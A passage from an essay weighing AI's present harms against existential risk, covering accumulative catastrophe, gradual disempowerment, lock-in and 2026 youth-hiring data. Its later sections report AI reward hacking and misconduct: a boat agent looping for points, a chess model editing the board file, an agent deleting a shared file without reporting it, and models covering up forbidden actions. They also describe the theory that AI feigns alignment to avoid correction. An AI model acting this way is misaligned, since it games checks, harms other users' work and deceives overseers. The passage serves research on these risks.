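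AI surveillance could help a repressive government detect opposition before it becomes a threat. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Since a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, surveillance is closer to an early stage of this danger than to something that makes a separate danger worse.

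The remaining pathways concern information. Search engines and social media use AI to choose what people see. They earn more when people stay longer, which favours posts that make people angry. As people become more divided and less informed, their representatives find it harder to compromise and pass laws. People may also refuse vaccines in a pandemic or reject measures against climate change. Convincing fake videos also make it easier for a politician caught on a real recording to dismiss it as fake.

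Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen combine these effects in a diagram. Relations between states connect to five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance connects only to the risk of a permanent repressive regime. They suggest relations between states may therefore deserve the most research, but call such comparisons "speculative at best", since the lines don't show how strong each effect is. They also largely set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, for example by helping people respond to a pandemic. They make a good case that today's AI could raise the risk in several ways, but they don't try to show that it raises the risk overall.

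Their argument also covers only some present harms. The pathway with the most connections starts with competition between governments, which may not hurt anyone until it leads to something worse. Surveillance and false information have a clear place in the diagram, but discrimination and job loss don't. Chin suggests that job loss could be connected too, because mass unemployment could cause political instability and the breakdown of society. He calls this a second-order effect, meaning an unintended consequence of an earlier effect, and says people often neglect such effects.

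### Two routes to catastrophe

For Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, AI mostly makes other dangers worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the harms of AI could also combine to cause a catastrophe themselves. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- **Decisive:** a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
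- **Accumulative:** many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers a collapse that it can't recover from.

Bostrom's paperclip story illustrates the decisive hypothesis. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it eliminates humanity to stop people from switching it off and to use their bodies as material. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which individual emissions do little damage but can together change the climate irreversibly.

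She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe how a catastrophe could develop. She treats the world as a network of systems, and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. An accumulative catastrophe would go through the following steps:

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software fault or a successful disinformation campaign.
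2. **Spread.** Connections carry the damage elsewhere, as when one power station fails and the rest of the grid has to take on its load.
3. **Amplification.** The effects reinforce each other. For example, one AI system makes an error, and other systems use its output and make the error worse.
4. **Threshold.** The damage reaches a point where society can no longer correct itself.
5. **Trigger.** A further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, starts the collapse.

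In a decisive catastrophe, fewer of these steps have to go wrong independently, because one machine causes the initial disruption, extends its influence to every important system, and becomes harder to stop with each success. In an accumulative catastrophe, many different AI systems cause disruptions that each affect only part of society, and the danger comes from how their effects interact.

### One chain through 2040

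Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with "The perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. One chain of events begins with household gadgets.

By 2040, even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet, and criminals break into them to steal people's identities. Each break-in looks like an isolated problem, but attackers can also link the devices into remotely controlled networks, called botnets, which they use to attack power grids and communications. Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, trading algorithms have made markets unstable, and fake videos have left people unsure what to believe.

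Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable markets crash. People riot, and officials struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have divided the public. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

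A detailed story can seem more likely than it is when each step is easy to imagine following from the last. A chain of six steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of only about 1.6%. But many different chains could lead to a collapse, so the total probability could be much higher than that of any one chain. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either probability.

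The final step is the least developed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption or catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. Blackouts, riots and regional wars are recoverable unless something stops people from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This helps explain how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why the survivors could never recover.

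History doesn't prove that they would recover either. Hiroshima recovered quickly, but it could draw on people and supplies from elsewhere. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no undamaged region to send help.

### Does a catastrophe have to be a single event?

Ord's definition of a catastrophe seems to rule out the accumulative route. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says he means "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together. For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment in history when humanity failed.

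Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish a catastrophe from its causes. A bridge may rust for thirty years and then fall in a second, and its collapse is a single event even though rust caused it. In Kasirzadeh's story, the attack on the power grids could be the decisive event, and the earlier harms would be the reason society didn't survive it. Ord's own idea of a risk factor allows for causes of this kind.

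His definition conflicts more clearly with scenarios that have no such moment, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over their roles. But if people permanently lost control of their future this way, the outcome would be as bad as one caused by a decisive event, even if his definition required a different word for it.

### Resistance and correction

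A more serious objection is that people usually try to stop their society from falling apart. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that Kasirzadeh's scenario and similar ones include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when rising unemployment leads voters to demand limits on automation.

Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect, and that this can change what happens. If customers expect their bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. If enough people expect AI to cause a disaster, they may act to prevent it. Jedlička calls the point at which such expectations redirect the development of AI a "social singularity". This point could come before any machine is capable of causing the disaster.

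People also organise. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, screenwriters went on strike for rules protecting them from AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt companies' training data. Many workers whose jobs are at risk today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so AI will affect them differently. For example, Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses.

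These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kasirzadeh also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance leads governments to increase it. Jedlička's claim that she includes only reinforcing feedback is fair for the 2040 story, but too strong for the paper as a whole. She allows for temporary recoveries and says researchers don't yet know how to tell when negative feedback will stop containing a crisis.

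Jedlička warns that we may be too optimistic about societies' ability to correct themselves because we live in one that survived its earlier technologies, and that AI more intelligent than people could disrupt this self-correction in new ways. Resistance could also turn violent. He imagines a conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost their livelihoods to it, which might stop a dangerous technology or trigger a collapse. His criticism gives us reason to think a smooth slide towards catastrophe is less likely, but we can't tell from it whether the total risk is higher or lower.

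### How much harm is too much?

A simple invented model helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose we could measure the strain on a society in points. Each year, new harms add *h* points. Existing strain creates more strain at a rate *g*, because people who already distrust the news, for example, are easier to deceive. At the same time, courts, elections, protests and repairs remove strain at a rate *c*. Then

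strain next year = (1 + *g* − *c*) × strain this year + *h*.

If *c* is larger than *g*, the strain levels off at *h*/(*c* − *g*). Otherwise it keeps growing. With *h* = 2, *g* = 5% and *c* = 15%, it levels off at 20 points. If surveillance and disinformation then make it harder for people to correct problems, and *c* falls to 8%, the strain rises towards 67 points. If a collapse becomes possible at 50, the strain will reach that level in about 34 years, even though the amount of new harm each year never increases.

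In these terms, Kasirzadeh worries that AI will reduce *c*, and Jedlička replies that *c* may rise as people notice the damage. Each could be right about different countries. Nobody has measured *c* or *g* for a real society or knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh says setting thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper and calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that could give early warning.

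Where the threshold is affects how much we gain by reducing present harms. The table shows roughly how long it takes before a collapse becomes possible, starting from 20 points of strain with *c* at 8%.

| Threshold | With 2 points of new harm a year | With 1 point of new harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 4 years | 15 years |
| 50 points | 34 years | Never |
| 80 points | Never | Never |

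Halving the new harm removes the danger of collapse if the threshold is 50 points. If the threshold is 25, society gains about 11 years to strengthen its institutions. If it is 80, there was never any danger of collapse, and halving the harm benefits only the people who would have suffered it.

### What research on social media can tell us

Researchers can study some of the feedback directly, at least in individuals. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety tests overlook harms that build up through repeated use. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and reasonable, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations, the chatbot may make it harder for the person to consider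 any other explanation.

Their evidence comes mostly from social media, which researchers have studied for longer. Brady and colleagues found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. This is an example of amplification, although the study measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt. Beyens and colleagues found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest, so an average could hide serious harm to a minority.

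The evidence on chatbots is more limited. Li and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks of conversations with an overly agreeable AI affected whom people turned to for advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

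Li and colleagues present social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, without assuming that chatbots have the same effects. They also use "accumulative" more loosely than Kasirzadeh does, for any harm that develops through repetition and feedback, whether or not it could end in collapse. Even if chatbots make many people lonelier or more suspicious, we would need further evidence that this weakens governments, and still more that the damage could become permanent.

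The research supports one step in Kasirzadeh's argument by showing that feedback can change people's behaviour without any single harmful event. It also suggests that correction can be difficult. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Bail and colleagues that showing people opposing political views can make them more polarised.

### A harm that leads nowhere

Even if Kasirzadeh is right about the general danger, Bismillah Bee's refused food card may have nothing to do with it. Samagra Vedika doesn't control a power grid, and a widow in Hyderabad paying too much for rice is unlikely to lead to a war. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, and she chose the ones in her story because they could affect whole systems. If present harms mattered only because they raised the risk of catastrophe, a harm with no connection to a catastrophe wouldn't matter, and nobody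 would have a reason to restore Bee's card.

Even when a present harm does raise the chance of catastrophe, that can't be the only reason to care about it. Suppose wrongly refusing families rice adds to the risk by making people distrust the state. Officials could then reduce the risk just as well by hiding the mistakes as by correcting them, if nobody found out. Almost everyone would object to hiding them, because the families would still have no rice.

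Present harms could also make a later catastrophe slightly less likely, if cases like Telangana's lead courts and voters to watch automated decisions more closely. In that case, someone who cared about present harms only as risk factors would have to count Bee's hunger as a benefit.

This uncertainty matters for longtermists because, on their figures, even a very weak connection could outweigh the harm itself. With 100 trillion people still to come, an event that raised the chance of extinction by one in 100 trillion would reduce the expected number of future lives by one. If we knew that each wrongful refusal raised the chance by at least that much, its value through the far future, *I*, could easily exceed its final value, *F*. But we don't know whether a single refusal raises or lowers the chance of extinction, so the large number of future people doesn't tell us whether *I* is positive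 or negative.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI's present harms may make existential risks worse "over and above the harms they are inflicting on present society", so they don't make the "only instrumental" claim. On this view, a harm's effect on existential risk is an extra reason to address it, which can help us choose between harms that are otherwise equally bad. A government that could repair only one of two faulty benefits systems this year might choose the one whose failure could cause unrest across the country, but the families who depend on the other system would still have the same claim to their food.

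## Whether harms of the transition fade or fix what comes after

When people call job loss from AI a transitional harm, they mean that it arises while society adapts to advanced AI. It doesn't follow that the harm will end when society has adapted. Suppose a company gives a bookkeeper's work to an AI system. Her loss could take one of three courses:

- It ends. She finds a comparable job within a year or two, and in time there is as much good work as before.
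- It leaves lasting damage without changing society's general direction. She never earns as much again, and some of the shops in her town close for good, but fifty years later the country has the same kind of economy and government it would have had anyway.
- It helps decide which lasting arrangement emerges. So many people lose their jobs that the owners of AI no longer need them, and those owners set rules that later generations can't change.

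Under the third possibility, what happens to bookkeepers today would matter to people in the far future. Greaves and colleagues use a golf-ball comparison in which the holes are persistent states, and such a harm affects which hole the ball drops into. They treat persistence as a matter of degree, since they call humanity's survival persistent, but less so than extinction. They also include damage that leaves society's direction unchanged, such as a warmer climate that slows economic growth and makes later generations poorer indefinitely.

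How long a harm lasts doesn't tell us whether it will determine what comes after. Mass unemployment could end within ten years but bring to power a government that nobody can ever remove. A region could stay poor for two centuries without affecting how anyone else lives.

### British wages in early industrialisation

When British industry first adopted machines, workers' wages lagged behind output for decades. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%, according to figures from Allen quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019). If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising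 by 123% while output rose by 90%.

The pause looks temporary from 1900, but someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 when it ended, so many of the people who went through it never saw the recovery.

Allen explains both the pause and its end by the growth of capital. New machines made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit doubled. Owners put much of that profit into more machines and factories, which needed people to run them, and eventually wages rose with output.

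Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputes part of this account. He agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers buy become more expensive compared with the things they make. For example, if a mill worker's pay rises by 40% while the price of cloth stays the same and food and rent rise by 25%, her employer must sell 40% more cloth to pay her, but she can buy only 12% more food and housing.

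If Crafts is right, the pause is weak evidence both that labour-saving machines reduce workers' share of income and that the share would recover after such a fall.

### Jobs and hiring in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. The study divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the study found no sign of widespread job loss.

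The researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 this shortfall was 15%. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. In jobs where people use AI mainly to assist workers rather than to replace their tasks, employment is steady or growing.

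Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks when they account for education and is larger than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, responding to an earlier version of the study, attributed the shortfall to the sharp rise in interest rates. That explanation has become less convincing because the shortfall kept growing long after rates peaked.

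French employers also seem to be hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that hiring had changed more than total employment. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 8% in the least exposed. The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. Firms that used AI intensively had not significantly reduced their total staff compared with other firms. People who already have jobs are keeping them, and most of the harm falls on those trying to enter exposed occupations. But Bergeaud and colleagues measured firms' AI use only in early 2026, after the difference in hiring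 had appeared, so they can't establish the cause either.

In Canada the pattern is the reverse. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, said that tariffs and changes in immigration make it hard to isolate any effect of AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work, but it also found that their risk of unemployment began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

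Experienced workers may be affected as well as beginners. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on a study by the credit insurer Coface and a research group that tracks threatened jobs. The study found that French vacancies in exposed occupations have grown more slowly than vacancies for other jobs in the same sector. The gap is about as large for posts requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one. The study found similar shortfalls in Germany and Sweden.

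The effect also depends on why firms use AI. In a European Central Bank survey, firms that used AI for research and innovation were hiring more, while firms that used it to cut labour costs were hiring less and laying off more workers. Only 15% of the firms using AI mentioned labour costs as a reason.

These studies make it likely that American and French employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. They don't show a general fall in employment. Four years is too short to tell whether the young people who missed out will catch up later.

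### From lost jobs to lost bargaining power

Employment figures don't measure workers' bargaining power. Suppose a company takes in £100,000 a week when its staff are working and nothing when they strike. If AI could keep 90% of the business running during a strike, the company would lose only £10,000 a week. The staff would have lost most of their bargaining power, but the loss wouldn't appear in payroll records because nobody would have lost a job or taken a pay cut.

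Workers could regain that power by moving into work that other people need and AI can't do. Whether enough of them manage this depends on how quickly such work appears and how long it takes to learn. Suppose AI displaces a million people a year, and each year a fifth of those still looking find comparable work. The number looking will rise to about 5 million. If AI then stops displacing people, nine-tenths of them will have found work after ten years. If it continues, unemployment will persist at about 5 million, even though the average person looks for only about five years. If AI also took over new kinds of work before people could learn them, so that only a twentieth found work each year, the number would rise towards 20 million.

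The loss could last longer if juniors miss out on training. People learn a profession partly by doing the simple tasks that firms often hand over to AI. Alliancy notes that the Banque de France study cites theoretical work on a lasting loss of skills, but nobody has yet confirmed such a loss in France. A firm that stops training juniors may run short of experienced staff ten years later. It might then pay more for experience and start training again, which would help workers, or it might give the senior work to AI too.

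Workers can also use political power. Britain's Parliament extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and unions won better conditions. So a harmful transition can help produce a lasting arrangement better than the old one. But those workers had strong bargaining power because factories couldn't run without them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. As AI takes over people's roles, this dependence weakens in several of them at once.

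Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages then make up a smaller share of total income, so businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

People currently write most stories and arguments and choose which ones to pass on. Ideas that are very bad for their followers tend to lose followers. If AI systems come to do most of this writing and choosing, an idea could spread without being good for anyone.

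Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work in government offices. If a government can raise most of its money by taxing AI profits and use AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, it has less reason to care what citizens think.

People might try to use one of these systems to protect another, for example by voting for laws that preserve jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws then help them make more money. Governments can use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

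Making AI systems obedient would not solve this problem. Even if every company had an AI that did exactly what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders might still want fewer employees. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They expect the loss of control to be worldwide and permanent, and think it could plausibly end in extinction because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well.

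Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some support for the link between a government's source of income and its treatment of citizens, since many of them are autocracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so relying on income from sources other than citizens' work doesn't always destroy existing institutions.

### How an arrangement could become permanent

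Even if people lost their influence, they might regain it later. No government has lasted forever, so anyone who expects a permanent loss has to explain what would be different this time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) try to do this in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all the intellectual work that people can. Lock-in means fixing institutions, values or a distribution of power so firmly that they are very hard to change later. They argue that AGI could remove many of the usual causes of change. Greaves and MacAskill's example of a government with AI police and an AI successor already covers two of these, rebellion and the deaths of rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider three others:

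- Information gets lost or distorted. Digital systems can detect and correct copying errors, and a regime could store backups in many places.
- Officials gradually reinterpret their orders. A regime could regularly compare its AI officials with the stored original and replace any that had changed.
- Foreign rivals win wars. A regime could rule this out only if it dominated the world or reached a lasting agreement with the other powers.

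They conclude that an institution with these advantages could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.001%, the regime would have a 99% chance of surviving that long.

The argument is about what would be possible, not what is likely. It assumes that people can build AGI that reliably keeps the goals they give it, and that someone gains enough power to use it this way. If AI systems turn out to be hard to control, they may be as unreliable for a dictator as human officials are.

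MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, leaving people little time to decide who may control AI armies, who owns resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have. People might have to make some of these decisions before they have superintelligent advisers to help, and the decisions could be hard to reverse.

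Value lock-in can lead to a bad outcome even without a tyrant. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as freezing today's moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. They generally treat mass unemployment as a disaster society could recover from. But they also list it, along with power concentration and value lock-in, among risks that can build up gradually, because automation could make people economically irrelevant.

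When unemployment happens could therefore matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose workers lose most of their bargaining power in 2035 and regain it in 2045. If nothing permanent happens in between, their loss is temporary. But if the owners of AI write rules in 2040 that nobody can later change, workers will still be bound by those rules after they regain their power.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

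The route from job loss to a permanent loss of control has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can do much of the work that people do for pay | Strong and growing quickly, as in the ten-hour freelance jobs that Paul Christiano cited |
| Employers hire fewer people for that work | Moderate for young people in the United States and France, but the Canadian figures don't fit |
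| Workers in general lose income and bargaining power | No general fall in jobs in the American payroll data; the studies of hiring don't measure bargaining power |
| Governments stop needing their citizens and treat them worse | Comparisons with oil states, which have exceptions |
| Nobody can reverse the result | Theoretical arguments about AI that doesn't yet exist |

Weak evidence for the later steps doesn't show that they won't happen. If the loss would be permanent, waiting to observe it would mean acting too late. But the current hiring figures would look much the same whether society is heading for disempowerment or an ordinary recovery, so they give little reason to favor either forecast.

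### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give reasons to expect a recovery. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society through a slow process that people can influence. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also consider electricity and the internet normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the first use of those products, and the much longer period in which organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers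 want proof that a system is reliable. They also expect many people to move into jobs that involve directing and checking AI. On this view, laws, schools and unions have time to adapt.

Some 2026 evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France early in the year and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. They concluded that adopting AI is now less of a challenge than using it to make lasting improvements, which is the gap between first use and reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In June, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judged in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the total effect on jobs was still impossible to determine, partly because firms' use of AI remained modest.

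Other evidence suggests the transition may not take decades. Two-thirds of those French firms were using generative AI just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, and the surveyed firms expect it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. AI's success at freelance jobs has also grown about twentyfold in a year. People had to redesign factories for electricity, but AI agents that can complete ten hours of work may be able to do part of the redesign needed for AI. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are slow to change.

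Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects on employment lag behind its capabilities, but the lag may be much shorter than they expect. The tenfold speedup in technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast would be especially hard on workers, because a bookkeeper couldn't train as a nurse ten times faster.

Gradual disempowerment could still happen if change were slow, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take many years. Slow change would give people more opportunities to notice the problem and respond. Jedlička objects that their scenario assumes technological progress will continue, when people may interrupt it. They would need to do so while they still had enough influence, and losing it slowly, with no obvious crisis, might not alarm them in time.

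### Whether a harm that ends counts for less

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and the job losses end without shaping anything that follows. The total harm would be smaller than if the losses had continued, but each year of hardship would matter just as much. Longtermists reject discounting by date, so they in particular can't give a bookkeeper's loss less weight merely because it will be over by 2045. The loss's value through the far future, *I*, may be close to zero, but its final value, *F*, is unchanged.

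People sometimes argue that society as a whole comes out ahead. Suppose automation costs the bookkeeper £60,000 in lost earnings and later saves 100,000 customers £1 each. The customers gain £100,000 in total, so they could repay her and still be £40,000 better off. Economists often treat a change as efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do and the bookkeeper is left £60,000 poorer.

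It would be different if the later gains went to her. If she retrained and earned £80,000 more over the rest of her career than she would have as a bookkeeper, the transition would have left her better off overall. But when a transition takes a generation or more, many of the people who gain are not the ones who lost. In Britain, workers in the 1880s earned far more than their great-grandparents had, but those higher wages came too late to help people who had gone hungry in 1810.

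Governments can compensate displaced workers within their lifetimes, for example by taxing AI profits to pay them an income. This could fully replace a bookkeeper's lost wages, but it wouldn't restore her bargaining power. Her employer had a reason to keep paying her because it needed her work. A government that needs neither her work nor her taxes could stop the payments, so she would depend on her vote still having influence.

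## Whether fixing today's systems prepares for more capable ones

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe can still support work on today's AI failures, because it may prepare people to handle more capable systems. If engineers can't stop a chatbot from inventing facts, they will probably struggle to control a system that is better than they are at science and persuasion. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that present work affects long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term. For example, a state buying software to check benefit claims might want a shorter contract if it expects much more capable systems within two years.

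How well present work prepares us depends on what carries over from it. Laws and institutions might, but so might three things that come from the research itself:

- technical methods, such as a way of training a model not to cheat
- evidence about how AI systems fail, which is useful even before anyone has a remedy
- people with the right skills and working habits, such as keeping test questions secret from whoever trains the model

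A remedy can stop working on the next model while the evidence and the skills remain useful.

### From a boat race to human disempowerment

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues from failures already seen that more capable systems will be harder to align. He calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want, so a chess program that plays as well as it can and still loses is weak rather than misaligned.

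One of his two cases is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the agent for its score, expecting it to try to win the race. Instead, the agent found a place where it could circle, crashing into another boat and a wall, and collect more points than it could by racing. This is reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure while failing at the task it was meant to measure. The other case is ChatGPT in January 2023, which insisted that 47 is larger than 64 and would make racist statements if a user asked it to pretend.

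Dung's argument then goes as follows:

1. These systems had the ability to behave better. Racing normally is easier than finding the loophole, and a less capable agent might have raced properly because it couldn't find one. Language models often give better answers when people reword the request, so they must have had the necessary knowledge already.
2. The two cases have features in common. The designers found the failures hard to predict and hard to fix, and they arose under different training methods. Some misalignment therefore seems to be the normal result of training an AI system.
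3. Greater capability makes parts of the problem worse. A more capable system can find more loopholes, and people have more trouble checking its work. If it were better at science than we are, we might not be able to tell its discoveries from its inventions.
4. A sufficiently capable system would bring new dangers. It might understand that it was in training, behave well until people could no longer switch it off, and then resist any attempt to change its goals.
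5. Misalignment could then become permanent, and engineers couldn't safely use trial and error to prevent it.

He also gives two reasons for optimism. Misaligned systems are less useful, so companies have a reason not to release them, and more capable systems may learn more reliably from human feedback. A forum commenter, suspected spinozist, is more optimistic. They can't think of many existing systems that people failed to align because the problem was technically too hard, and say most of the well-known failures either got fixed or came from developers' conflicting incentives. Experts have disagreed about the risk for years. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that in an informal 2021 survey, some safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%.

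The inference is weakest between the third step and the fourth. The first three steps generalise from only two real failures, both involving the same broad kind of AI, as Dung acknowledges. The fourth depends on the theory that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, which Thorstad criticises. A boat going round in circles is no evidence that an AI system would hide its intentions. More relevant evidence has emerged since 2023. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden.

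Dung's fourth step is also a problem for anyone who values present work as preparation. If the worst failures of future systems will be of a new kind, fixes for today's failures may not help much. Even if his argument is right that advanced AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that fixing chatbots will make advanced AI safer.

### How often AI agents cheat

Early evidence supported Dung's claim that more capable systems do more reward hacking. In February 2025, TIME reported on an experiment in which Palisade Research asked seven models to beat a chess program far stronger than any of them. The slightly older models tried to hack the game only when the researchers prompted them to, but two newer ones, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, tried on their own. In one game, o1-preview edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

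Newer results don't fit this pattern as well. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, set in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

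The table gives some of the results, mostly from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't have to increase with capability. The differences between models matter to anyone using them today, because an agent with 50 chances to cheat in a working day would cheat about twice at a rate of 4.1% and about 31 times at 62.8%. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also tests models privately for AI companies.

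It is less clear what we can infer from the rates about stronger systems. Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control". TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its claim that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse problems when more is at stake. One experiment gives this some support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, after which it cheated much more on tasks where the harm would be serious. This shows that cheating can spread from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones, but not that stopping the minor cheating would also prevent the serious kind.

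Rates also vary from one test to another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test that the Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, and every other model cheated at least 39% of the time. If two tests of today's agents differ this much, neither can precisely predict how often a future agent will cheat.

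### Ten failures in small models

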